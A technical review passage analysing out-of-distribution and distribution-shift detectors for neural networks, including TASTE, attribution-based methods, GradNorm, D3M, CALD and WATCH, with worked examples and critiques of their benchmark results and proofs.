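Cheng's monitor accepts any change within its limit, including one that reverses the steering. A more selective detector would weigh each change by how much it affects the network's output. Kozyra and Reinert designed TASTE (Task-Aware Stein operators) to do this. It works with an already trained network and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it needs a second model that has learned the distribution of the training data.

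### Two gradients in one score

Let f(x) be a single number that the network outputs, such as the probability of the predicted class, and let p(x) be the density of the training data. The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises f fastest. The density gradient, ∇log p, points toward more typical inputs. For a standard normal distribution it equals −x, so at x = 3 it is −3, a large gradient pointing back toward the mean.

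TASTE combines the two in a formula called the Langevin Stein operator:

L f(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The Laplacian Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f and measures how sharply the output curves. The other term is large when the output changes along the direction that leads back to typical data.

L f averages exactly zero over the training distribution, so a TASTE score far from zero in either direction is suspicious. For example, if x is a single input with a standard normal distribution and f(x) = x², the Laplacian is 2 and the product of the gradients is −x · 2x = −2x². Since x² averages 1, the two terms cancel on average. The general proof treats p∇f as the flow of a fluid, with p times L f as the net outflow at each point. Whatever leaves one region enters the next, so the total over all space is the flow through a very distant boundary, where p is practically zero.

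Now suppose the new data have density q. By the same argument, Δf + ∇log q · ∇f averages zero over the new data. Subtracting this from the average of L f removes the Laplacian and leaves

average of L f over q = −average over q of ∇f · ∇log(q/p)

The shift direction, ∇log(q/p), points toward inputs that have become more common relative to the training data. If it is perpendicular to the network's gradient everywhere, their inner product is zero, so the average score stays at zero however large the shift is.

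In the earlier example with two independent features, only feature 1 affects the answer. If f is feature 1, TASTE gives the points (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) the same score. The Mahalanobis distance rises from 1 at the first point to 5.1 at the second.

### A shift of ten units

Kozyra and Reinert tested the idea on two independent, normally distributed inputs. They trained a small network to predict x₂ − x₁, then moved sets of 1,000 test points by 10 units in different directions. If the network has learned its target exactly, the gradient of the output is (−1, 1), the Laplacian is zero and the density gradient is (−x₁, −x₂), so the TASTE score is x₁ − x₂.

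| Direction of the move | Average output | Average TASTE score | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −2.8 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −52.8 |
| (1, 0) | −10 | 10 | −52.8 |
| (1, −1) | −14.1 | 14.1 | −52.8 |

A likelihood detector would flag all three moves equally, although the move along (1, 1) does not change the output. The trained network's behavior roughly matched the predictions in the table. Its error and the size of its TASTE score both peaked along (1, −1) and the opposite direction, while the log-likelihood stayed nearly constant.

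The score tracks changes in the network's output rather than its error. A network that had learned x₂ − x₁ perfectly would make no errors after any of these shifts, but its score would still reach 14.1. The trained network made errors along (1, −1) because it had to extrapolate to outputs far outside the range in its training data. In this example the score is also just the output with its sign reversed, so an engineer could have caught the harmful shift by monitoring the average output.

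Kozyra and Reinert also examined a simpler operator that uses the value of f where TASTE uses the gradient of f. For a move of 10 units at an angle θ from the x₁ axis, the simpler operator's average response is 100 cos 2θ. This is zero along (1, −1), the most harmful direction, which is one reason they chose the Langevin operator.

### Correlated inputs

The two inputs in that test were independent, which matters because the TASTE score can change with an input the network ignores when the inputs are correlated. For example, if x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network outputs x₁, the score is −(x₁ − 0.9x₂)/0.19. If x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same, the output does not change, but the score rises by 4.7, or about two of its standard deviations on the training data. A threshold that flags 5% of training inputs would flag about 54% of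 the shifted ones.

This is consistent with the identity, because the shift direction there is a property of the densities. The data moved along (0, 1), but the shift direction is (−4.7, 5.3). The two inputs rose and fell together in training, so when only x₂ rises, x₁ looks too low. The shift direction therefore has a negative component along x₁, the input the network uses.

TASTE can thus be over-sensitive even in the strictest sense. The problem could be common in images, where neighboring pixels usually have similar values and a network may respond more strongly to one pixel than to its neighbor.

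### Moving and turning digits

Kozyra and Reinert tested the TASTE score on MNIST digits, which they placed on a larger blank background so that a digit could move without being cut off. They moved the digits by increasing distances in random directions, or rotated them by increasing angles, and averaged the score over each altered test set. Moving the digits hardly affected the classifier's accuracy or the score. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell and the score rose steadily. Likelihood did not separate the moved digits from the rotated ones.

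The design of the two models explains much of why the score stayed nearly flat when digits were moved. The density model has four layers of 3-by-3 filters, so each density gradient depends on a patch of only 9 by 9 pixels. When a digit moves across a blank background, its density gradients move with it and keep their values. The classifier averages its features over the whole image before it chooses a label, so its gradients move in nearly the same way. The product of the two sets of gradients therefore barely changes. A density model that had learned that digits sit in the center would have been a harder test, because it would rate every moved digit as unlikely and only the classifier's gradients could keep the score down.

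The rotation result depends less on this design. It also shows that the Laplacian is useful, since the score followed the rotation more steadily when the Laplacian was estimated more accurately. But both results are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show how often TASTE would flag an individual moved digit.

### Benchmark results

On larger benchmarks, Kozyra and Reinert took the density gradient from diffusion models that other groups had trained. They scored each image separately and counted every altered image as OOD. These are the AUROC figures for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

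| Detector | Attacked images | Corrupted images | Moved, turned or otherwise perturbed | Other datasets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | 61.4% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 76.5% | 63.0% |
| ViM | 55.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% | 81.7% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 58.8% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 60.6% |
| Energy | 35.5% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 85.2% | 58.7% |
| MSP | 35.8% | 61.2% | 59.8% | 80.3% | 57.5% |

TASTE had the best overall average, but every other detector in the table was better at recognizing images from other datasets. Its lead came from attacked images, and mainly from strong attacks. Against one standard attack, its AUROC was 86.1% for changes of up to 8/255 but 47.9% for changes of up to 2/255.

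ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, and the probability of the predicted class gives little information about the other 999. Kozyra and Reinert therefore built an extended version that calculates how fast each class probability changes along the density gradient. These 1,000 rates always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so the extended version adds only the 50 highest and the 50 lowest. It leaves out the Laplacian, which takes too much computation to estimate well at this size.

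| Detector | Attacked images | Other datasets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE, extended | 77.4% | 84.9% | 79.9% |
| TASTE | 74.2% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 67.9% | 92.6% | 76.1% |
| SCOPED | 78.7% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| ViM | 37.6% | 94.3% | 56.5% |
| MSP | 25.4% | 86.6% | 45.8% |

(SCOPED is a detector built on a diffusion model.) The extended version again had the best overall average, which covers ten sets of attacked images and five other datasets. On the other datasets, it scored more than nine points below ViM and slightly below MSP. If attacked images counted for less than about 45% of the average, the Mahalanobis distance would score higher overall. The extended version also took about 124 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for MSP.

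The corruption tests penalize detectors for ignoring harmless corruption, as TASTE is designed to do. Suppose that the network still classifies 80% of corrupted photographs correctly, and that an ideal detector gives those the same scores as clean photographs and ranks the other 20% below everything else. Its AUROC would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. An over-sensitive detector that separated all the corrupted photographs from the clean ones would reach 100%. TASTE's 61.9% could therefore mean that it correctly ignores harmless corruption, or that it reacts weakly to harmful and harmless corruption alike.

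The results for individual changes are less favorable to TASTE. It reached 63.2% on translated CIFAR-10 photographs and 68.2% on rotated ones, so it reacted to translation, unlike in the digit experiment. Energy reacted more strongly to both (68.8% and 73.5%), and the Mahalanobis distance reacted less (57.6% and 61.1%). The gap between translation and rotation was about five points for both TASTE and Energy, so weighting by the input gradient did not make TASTE noticeably better than Energy at telling the two apart.

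The best evidence that the weighting matters comes from removing it. A detector that used only the length of the density gradient reached an AUROC of 63.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 44.5% on other datasets. Adding the network's gradient lowered the first figure to 61.9% and raised the second to 76.5%. The weighting thus slightly reduced the reaction to changes of appearance and greatly improved the detection of images that the network could not classify. Removing the Laplacian made little difference, lowering the overall AUROC from 63.0% to 62.5%.

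### Flat gradients and canceling responses

A gradient describes only how the output changes close to the input. Suppose the training data center on 0 and the new data on 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the network's output climbs from 0 to 1 in a narrow band around 5. The shift changes the output from about 0 to about 1 for nearly every input. But the output is flat again around 10, so its gradient is almost zero there, and so is the average TASTE score.

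A classifier's output often has a small gradient, because class probabilities flatten out as they approach 0 or 1. With two classes and a leading probability of P, the gradient of P is P(1 − P) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.001 when P is 0.999. An input that the network classifies confidently but wrongly can therefore have a TASTE score close to zero, and it also passes MSP.

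The same factor can cause false alarms. If a slight blur lowers P from 0.999 to 0.9, the factor rises about ninetyfold, although the label stays the same. TASTE partly measures confidence, so it shares some of MSP's over-sensitivity under the looser standard, which only requires the label to stay the same.

Scores of opposite sign can also cancel when averaged. In the two-dimensional test, suppose half the new points move 10 units along (1, −1) and half along (−1, 1). The two halves average 14.1 and −14.1, so the overall average is zero. An alarm on individual inputs avoids this if it uses the absolute value of the score, as Kozyra and Reinert propose. For the benchmarks, however, they ranked images by the signed score, which puts equally harmful moves like these at opposite ends of the ranking.

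### Estimating the density gradient

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so TASTE uses a model's estimate of its gradient. Because this estimate is imperfect, the score no longer averages zero on the training data. Kozyra and Reinert correct this by subtracting the average score on held-out training images, but the correction is exact only while the data distribution stays the same. For example, if errors in the estimate add 0.5 to the score of bright images and subtract 0.5 from dark ones, they cancel in an even mixture. In a batch of bright images, they raise the average by 0.5 even if brightness has no effect on the network.

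Diffusion models add a further error because they estimate the density gradient of noisy images. On ImageNet-1K, replacing the diffusion model with a low-resolution one lowered the average AUROC on other datasets from 74.5% to 69.0% and made the calculation about four times as fast. This test used the predicted class's logit instead of its probability. The loss is moderate, but no simple check shows in advance whether a density model is good enough.

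TASTE's score is a sum with one term for each input value, so it can also show which pixels contributed most to an alarm. An operator could then see whether the alarm came from the object or from a scratch at the edge of the picture. On photographs of manufactured goods, maps of these contributions separated defective pixels from sound ones with an AUROC of 86.8% for surfaces such as textiles, but only 61.2% for objects. Neither model had been trained on images of these goods. The paper says the density model in this test was trained on ImageNet, but the file it names is a model of celebrity faces, so the test may understate how well TASTE could do with a suitable model.

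Even with a perfect density gradient, TASTE would depend on what the network has learned to use. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes heat maps showing an image classifier responding to the flowers and branches around a butterfly or bird. If such a network's output changes with the branches, a detector that weighs changes by the network's gradient will respond to new branches too. The network's behavior justifies the alarm, although a person would call the change irrelevant. The paper's method addresses the cause by retraining the network to respond less to the background.

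### Attributions for tabular data

Instead of gradients, a detector can use attributions, which divide a prediction among the input features. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players. The Shapley values for one prediction add up to its difference from the average prediction. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. A feature that the model ignores always has a Shapley value of zero.

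Mougan and colleagues' detector tests data in batches. It trains a second classifier to tell the attributions of new data from those of held-out familiar data, and it raises an alarm only if that classifier does better than guessing. In one experiment, the target was the product of two features plus noise, and a third feature had no effect. When the researchers raised the third feature by one standard deviation in 50,000 samples, a test on the inputs reported a shift, but tests on the predictions and the attributions did not. The attribution test therefore avoided an alarm that would have been false by the unchanged-output standard.

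Attributions can still change when predictions do not. Suppose a model adds two features, and the first ranges from 0 to 1 in training and the second from 1 to 2. If the new data swap these ranges, the distribution of the sums stays the same. Inputs of (0.4, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.4) both give a prediction of 2, but the attributions change from −0.1 and 0.1 to 1.1 and −1.1. The detector raises an alarm even though the model still correctly applies the same rule. Mougan and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage because the model reaches its predictions in a different way. A similar argument supports raising an alarm when a ruler changes the basis of a diagnosis, but here both features are legitimate evidence.

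More sensitive detectors also score better in their comparisons. In one comparison, they gradually increased the correlation between two features while keeping the rule for the target the same. The attribution detector's output followed the correlation closely (0.99), slightly better than a similar detector that used predictions (0.96) and far better than one that used inputs (0.18). But a model that had learned the rule well could stay accurate throughout, so a strong response is not necessarily useful. On census data with a growing share of people from a group absent from training, a simple statistical test on the inputs followed that share as closely as the attributions did (0.99 against 0.98). An earlier version of the paper, by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), left open whether the approach would work for images and text.

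### Gradient-based detectors that do not ignore irrelevant change

*NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution to endoscopy images. It estimates how much each neuron in the last hidden layer contributes to the output and compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. A neuron with no effect on the output does not affect this comparison. But the final score multiplies the result by the total activity of the least relevant neurons, a factor that draws on the null-space work of Cook and colleagues. If a change that does not affect the output raises that activity from 3 to 4.5 and leaves the result of the comparison at 2, the score rises from 6 to 9.

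Chhetri and colleagues wanted this factor because the less relevant neurons may reveal diseases that the network never learned. On one endoscopy dataset with a vision transformer, NERO reached an AUROC of 82.0%, compared with 77.0% for the next best detector. On another, the Mahalanobis distance reached 94.5%, compared with 92.7% for NERO. The tests covered only classes absent from training, not harmless changes.

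Many detectors described as gradient-based, such as GradNorm, use the gradient with respect to the network's weights. This gradient measures how the output would change if the weights changed, whereas TASTE requires a measure of how the output changes with the input. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) contrasts GradNorm with ODIN, an older detector that uses the input gradient, but only to shift the image slightly toward a more confident prediction before computing the softmax score.

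Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, examine what GradNorm measures. Its score is proportional to

(|z₁| + … + |z_D|) × (|1/K − p₁| + … + |1/K − p_K|)

where z₁ to z_D are the features in the last hidden layer and p₁ to p_K are the class probabilities. One factor is the size of the features and the other is a kind of confidence. If a change in the null space shrinks the features by 20% and leaves the logits alone, GradNorm's score also falls by 20%. The confidence factor alone would not move. It also detected better, with an average AUROC of 93.5% over six pairs of small-image datasets, against 90.6% for GradNorm. Igoe and colleagues conclude that such detectors do not owe their success to gradients.

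*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) also uses weight gradients. It measures what fraction of an input's gradient lies in the space spanned by the average gradients of the known classes. It ranked among the top three detectors in nearly all of six benchmark settings, but it has no built-in way to ignore changes that do not affect the output. A logit is the product of the class weights and the features, so its gradient with respect to those weights is the feature vector. Moving the features within the null space of the class weights therefore changes the gradient but not the logit.

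*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) addresses missed detections by using gradients to find the features responsible for unjustified confidence and then suppressing them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) slightly varies the network's weights and measures how the class probabilities change. With CIFAR-10 as training data, one version scored 86.5% on near-OOD data, below MSP (88.0%) and the nearest-neighbor method (90.6%). Another version scored 93.9% on far-OOD data, the highest of the four methods.

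None of these detectors can detect a change that affects only the correct labels. TASTE and the attribution methods use the inputs, the network and the training data, and all three can stay the same while the rule that links inputs to labels changes. Nguyen and colleagues created this situation by permuting the labels of ten tabular datasets without altering any input. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the datasets the AUROC of their detector stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. When they changed only the class proportions, accuracy barely changed, and the detector responded wherever the new proportions noticeably altered the distribution of inputs.

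## Studies of monitors that look for loss of accuracy in batches of data

An operator's decision to keep running a network, retrain it or switch it off depends on whether the network has become less accurate on the data now arriving. This doesn't require a verdict on every input. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a loss of accuracy shows up only across many inputs, and monitors that look for such a loss examine batches or continuous streams.

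Detecting a loss of accuracy takes a fair amount of data, even with the true labels. If a network is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy in a batch of 128 inputs varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, so a real loss of 5 points can be mistaken for chance variation. Without labels, an operator can compare the new inputs or their scores with old ones, but the dimmer-lamp example shows that such a comparison also reliably detects harmless changes. Several research groups have therefore looked for a quantity that they can compute without labels and that changes only when accuracy falls.

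### Training a copy to contradict the network

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) proposed a test called Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Detectron trains copies of the network to disagree with the original network's predictions on a new batch while still classifying the training data correctly. It raises an alarm if the copies disagree with many more predictions than they do on batches similar to the training data.

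Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1, and the network outputs "positive" for inputs above 0.5. A copy that classifies the training data correctly must also switch its output near 0.5, so for inputs between 0 and 1 it can differ from the network only on the few close to that point. If the new inputs lie between 2 and 3, a flexible copy can output "negative" for everything above 1.5 and differ from the network on all of them.

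However, the true answer between 2 and 3 may well be "positive", in which case the network is right every time and the alarm is false. Disagreement shows only that the training data do not determine the answer, not that the network is wrong. The result also depends on the copies. A copy that could switch its answer only once would have to answer "positive" above 1, like the original, and there would be no alarm.

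### D3M and what its guarantee covers

Detectron needs the training data and further training while the network is in use. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, object that privacy rules may forbid keeping patient records with a deployed system, and that a small device may lack the computing power for further training. Their monitor, D3M, avoids both requirements by giving the network a last layer that outputs a range of plausible logits for each input instead of a single set.

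To check a batch, D3M draws logits for every input, turns them into probabilities and picks each input's label at random according to those probabilities. It repeats this many times, measures how often each resulting set of labels differs from the network's ordinary answers, and keeps the highest rate. If the set that differs most does so on 7 inputs in a batch of 50, the rate is 14%. D3M calculates this rate beforehand for many familiar batches, and raises an alarm if the new batch's rate is higher than, say, 95% of the familiar batches' rates.

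This procedure is close to averaging MSP over a batch. An input whose top class has a probability of 0.9 gets a contradicting label in about one draw in ten, and an input whose top class has a probability of 0.6 gets one in about four draws in ten. D3M should therefore be about as over-sensitive as MSP, and about as likely to miss confident errors.

The table shows the share of shifted batches, each with 50 inputs, that each of four monitors flagged at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The network was less accurate on all three kinds of new data, so a higher share is better.

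| Monitor | Heart patients, new hospital | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Classifier that tells old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |

CIFAR-10.1 is a second set of photographs, collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. D3M did about as well as Detectron on the slides and worse on CIFAR-10.1 and the heart patients. Its results on the heart patients varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs.

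Only one of the tests by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues involved a harmless shift. They trained a network on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on later records, half a year at a time. Accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while other monitors raised more. One hospital dataset is limited evidence for a general claim, but most image benchmarks don't test harmless shifts.

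D3M also comes with a proof that an idealized version of it rarely raises false alarms. This version searches through every sufficiently accurate model, and the proof assumes two classes and a fixed rule linking inputs to labels. The false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by at most a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows relative to the complexity of the models. For a large neural network, that term can be too large for the bound to be informative.

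The proof also counts a shift as harmless only if no accurate model contradicts the network more often on the new data than on the old. The network that correctly answers "positive" between 2 and 3 does not meet this condition, so the guarantee does not protect its operator from false alarms.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues try to close this gap by proving that enough extra disagreement implies a real loss of accuracy. Their condition uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new data give to any one event. If this distance is at most κ, the condition requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error allowed on familiar data. But disagreement between the copy and the network is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and no real shift satisfies the condition. With κ = 0.3, for example,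 the required rise is at least 0.6, but the largest possible rise is 0.3.

### How CALD works

Nguyen and colleagues adapted the idea to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which learn from millions of synthetic tables how to fill in a missing column. Given a new table with some labeled rows, a PFN labels the rest in one pass without further training. Their monitor, Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), adjusts only the PFN's decoder, the small final part that turns features into class scores.

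CALD needs a batch of unlabeled new rows and an "anchor" of labeled familiar rows, with 128 rows in each for the main tests. It combines two losses:

anchor loss = average over the anchor of −log q(y | x)

disagreement loss = average over the new batch of [1/(C − 1)] × Σ −log q(c | x), summed over every class c except ŷ

Here q is the probability the adjusted network assigns, y is the true label, ŷ is the PFN's answer before adjustment, and C is the number of classes. The first loss is low when the network is right about the anchor, and the second, the disagreement loss, is low when the network gives little probability to its original answers on the new rows. With two classes, a row's disagreement loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, when the network gives its original answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 when that probability falls to 0.5.

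CALD takes 50 small steps that reduce the sum of the two losses, then records the anchor loss. A low value suggests a shift. If the new rows resemble the anchor, any adjustment that changes the network's predictions on them also worsens its predictions on the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. But if the new rows are different, both losses can fall together.

Gradients make this precise. Let g_a and g_e be the gradients of the anchor and disagreement losses, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. To a first approximation, one step changes the anchor loss by

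−η (‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e)

Suppose ‖g_a‖² is 1 throughout. Fifty steps with η = 0.001 lower the anchor loss by 0.01 if the two gradients conflict and g_a · g_e is −0.8, and by 0.05 if the gradients are perpendicular.

CALD repeats the procedure on 50 familiar batches to set the threshold. It raises an alarm when the anchor loss for a new batch falls below the 5th percentile of those results. If nothing has shifted and the engineer has fixed all settings in advance, the chance of an alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%.

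CALD can be over-sensitive even when the logits are identical. When it adjusts only the last layer, which worked about as well as adjusting the whole decoder, each row's contribution to g_e is proportional to the row's features. Changing those features along the last layer's null space does not affect the PFN's original output, but it can change g_a · g_e and therefore the anchor loss.

### Results on 14 datasets

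Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other monitors on 14 datasets. Seven were ordinary tabular data, and seven were images or texts that a pretrained network had turned into columns of numbers. The table shows how often each monitor correctly raised no alarm on the seven shifts that were benign by the study's 4.8-point limit. CALD has two columns because they ran it on two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL.

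| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Nearest neighbor | Mahalanobis | MSP | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 0% | 0% | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 78% | 71% | 78% | 92% | 87% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 76% |
| Folktables | −3.1 | 23% | 12% | 53% | 98% | 42% |
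| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 0% | 0% | 63% | 27% | 97% |

The nearest-neighbor monitor raised an alarm on every batch in five of the seven datasets, and the Mahalanobis monitor did so in four. In five datasets, CALD raised no alarm on at least three-quarters of batches with at least one of the two PFNs. An operator runs only one PFN, however, and neither PFN alone achieved this in more than four datasets.

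A monitor that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score in that table, so the next table adds the harmful shifts. The figures are simple averages of the published rates. GradOrth scores how much of an input's features lies in the main directions of the training data.

| Monitor | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 13% | 64% |
| Nearest neighbor | 14% | 86% |
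| MSP | 45% | 95% |
| GradOrth | 64% | 76% |
| CALD, TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| CALD, TabICL | 57% | 95% |

CALD on TabICL has the best balance, but its lead over MSP is modest. On TabPFN, CALD does worse than GradOrth on benign shifts and about the same on harmful ones. CALD is also slower, taking 8.4 seconds per batch on TabPFN and 2.8 seconds on TabICL, while no other monitor takes more than 0.67 seconds.

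The 4.8-point limit that separates benign from harmful is also somewhat questionable, because it depends on the number of test rows and not on a judgment of acceptable harm. It equals √(ln 20 / N), where N is the number of rows (1,280 here), so ten times as many rows would lower it to 1.5 points. If the measured losses stayed the same, Credit Default, Folktables, Bank Marketing and CelebA would then count as harmful, and alarms on them would be correct.

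In Bank Marketing, the familiar rows describe telephone sales calls from May to August 2008, and the new ones describe calls from October and November, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Interest rates and consumer confidence, both columns in the table, had changed abruptly. The PFN's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 85.9%. Every monitor raised an alarm on more than half the batches, and those alarms might have been useful to a bank.

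### Why movement and harm come apart

Diabetes Readmission is a clearer failure. The familiar rows are emergency admissions and the new rows are planned admissions, on which the PFN was slightly more accurate. Yet with TabPFN, the anchor loss fell by more than it did for tissue slides from a new hospital, on which the network's accuracy dropped by 8.9 points.

Nguyen and colleagues explain such cases with a short lemma. Let ℓ be 1 where the network is wrong and 0 where it is right, and let r be the number of times more common an example is in the new data than in the old. The loss of accuracy is then

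average over the old data of (r − 1) × ℓ

Examples the network gets right have ℓ = 0, so it makes no difference how common they become. Suppose the data fall into three groups, and the network is always right on groups A and B and always wrong on group M.

| Data | Group A | Group B | Group M | Accuracy | Average of one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% | 10% | 90% | 1.8 |
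| First shift | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 3.4 |
| Second shift | 45% | 40% | 15% | 85% | 1.9 |

The last column assumes that the feature equals 0 in group A, 4 in group B and 2 in group M. The first shift moves 40% of the data from A to B and does not reduce accuracy. The second moves 5% of the data into M, where the network errs. For M, r is 1.5, so accuracy falls by 0.10 × 0.5, or 5 points. A monitor that tracks the feature's average would react 16 times as strongly to the first shift as to the second.

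CALD's statistic also depends on features from all three groups. In an artificial test with two features, it did not respond to a harmless shift of 0.7 standard deviations along the class boundary, but it did respond to shifts of 2.1 and 7.1.

The lemma is exact, but Nguyen and colleagues overstate it when they conclude that no feature-based monitor can track harm perfectly. If the rule linking inputs to labels stays fixed, an engineer could use labeled old data to learn where in feature space the network tends to err, then measure how much new data lands there. The lemma does rule out using the size of a movement as a measure of its harm. It covers only examples that could have occurred in the old data, so it does not apply to new kinds of object.

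### How the settings affect the comparison

CALD's learning rate controls how far the decoder moves. For the results in both tables of monitors, Nguyen and colleagues tried three learning rates on each dataset and kept the largest one that gave a stable difference between familiar and shifted batches. To choose it, they used batches they already knew to be shifted, which an operator would not have. The 7% bound on false alarms therefore does not apply to those results.

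They also ran CALD with the learning rate fixed at 0.001, a version that the bound does cover. On unshifted data, it flagged 6.4% to 6.8% of batches, depending on the test conditions. With TabPFN, it raised no alarm on 50% of benign batches and flagged 80% of harmful ones, about the same as before. Results on individual datasets changed more. On CIFAR-10.1, for instance, the share of flagged batches fell from nearly 100% to 71%.

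CALD was silent on Adult Income because the anchor loss rose instead of falling, and CALD raises an alarm only for a fall. Its statistic still perfectly separated the familiar rows, which describe men, from the new rows, which describe women, with an AUROC of 100%. The same reversal explains its high scores on Folktables with TabPFN and CelebA with TabICL. CALD stayed mostly silent without such a reversal only on Amazon Reviews and, with TabICL, on Credit Default.

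MSP's result of 0% on Adult Income looks like the opposite accident. Nguyen and colleagues chose the direction of each competing method's score so that its AUROC was above 50%. If the network grew more confident on the women's rows, as its higher accuracy there suggests, this choice would have made MSP raise an alarm when confidence rose.

Another of their experiments supports that interpretation. They combined CALD at the fixed learning rate with the drop in confidence, which is the average probability of the true label on familiar rows minus the average MSP on the new batch.

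| Alarm condition (TabPFN) | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 50% | 80% |
| Drop in confidence alone | 76% | 97% |
| Both together | 83% | 77% |

As Nguyen and colleagues report, the combination improves on CALD. On Diabetes Readmission, the share of cases with no alarm rose from 0% to 100%. But monitoring the drop in confidence did better than CALD on both measures without any extra training, and it never raised an alarm on Adult Income. It failed completely on Bank Marketing, where the PFN became much less confident but only a little less accurate. It would also miss a shift that left the network confidently wrong.

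### Monitors that use some true labels

The most reliable way to avoid alarms about harmless changes is to count the network's errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas, who define a shift as harmful if it raises the error rate by more than a set tolerance, built a monitor that does this from labeled examples as they arrive. It calculates an upper bound on the network's original error rate and a lower bound on its average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The bounds account for repeated checking, so the operator can cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however strange the inputs look.

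Labels are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues stretch them with a method called prediction-powered risk monitoring. A second model labels the inputs that nobody has checked, and a few true labels correct its mistakes:

estimated error = synthetic error on unlabeled inputs + (true error − synthetic error on labeled inputs)

"Synthetic error" is the share of the network's answers that differ from the second model's labels. Suppose it is 8% on 1,500 unlabeled inputs. On 100 labeled inputs, it is 9%, while the true error is 12%. The synthetic error is 3 points too low on the labeled inputs, so the method adds 3 points to the 8% and estimates an error of 11%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier, so the method gives that model's labels less weight.

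In one test, CIFAR-10 photographs became gradually noisier, and each step included one labeled and 15 unlabeled images. The network's average error passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only true labels at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model harder questions, the alarm was delayed by about 220 steps with synthetic labels and 250 without.

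The gain is modest, and both monitors were slow. They might be even slower in practice, because the image test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and an operator who wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer. Averaging the error rate over all steps since deployment also adds delay. If the error rate is 5% for 900 steps and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 300 steps to reach 10%.

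*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses true labels as they arrive, but compares each error with what would be expected for the current mix of inputs. In its example, a network predicts the risk of sepsis from a patient's age. If the share of young adults rises from 20% to 60%, WATCH counts each young adult in the earlier data three times as much, and each older patient half as much. It raises no alarm, because the young adults are familiar and easy to predict.

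WATCH turns each new error into a p-value, the weighted share of errors that are at least as large. It then bets against the assumption that the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The stake starts at 1, and each bet on small values multiplies it by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4. If the assumption holds, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise the stake above 100 and set off an alarm at that threshold.

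A second monitor tracks only the inputs and helps to identify the cause. Both monitors react if patients are much older than any in the earlier data, because reweighting cannot compensate for the difference. If a new strain of infection makes sepsis more severe in children, only the monitor that uses the outcomes reacts. CALD missed this kind of change, in which the labels changed but the inputs did not.

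Reweighting can hide a loss of accuracy that an operator would want to know about. In the second shift in the table of groups, the share of examples that the network gets wrong rose from 10% to 15%. With the right weights, 15% would be the expected error rate for WATCH, so the 5-point drop in accuracy would give no grounds for an alarm. Prinster and colleagues would handle such a shift by widening the range of answers that the system reports. WATCH can also bet on large p-values, so errors that are smaller than expected could set off an alarm too.

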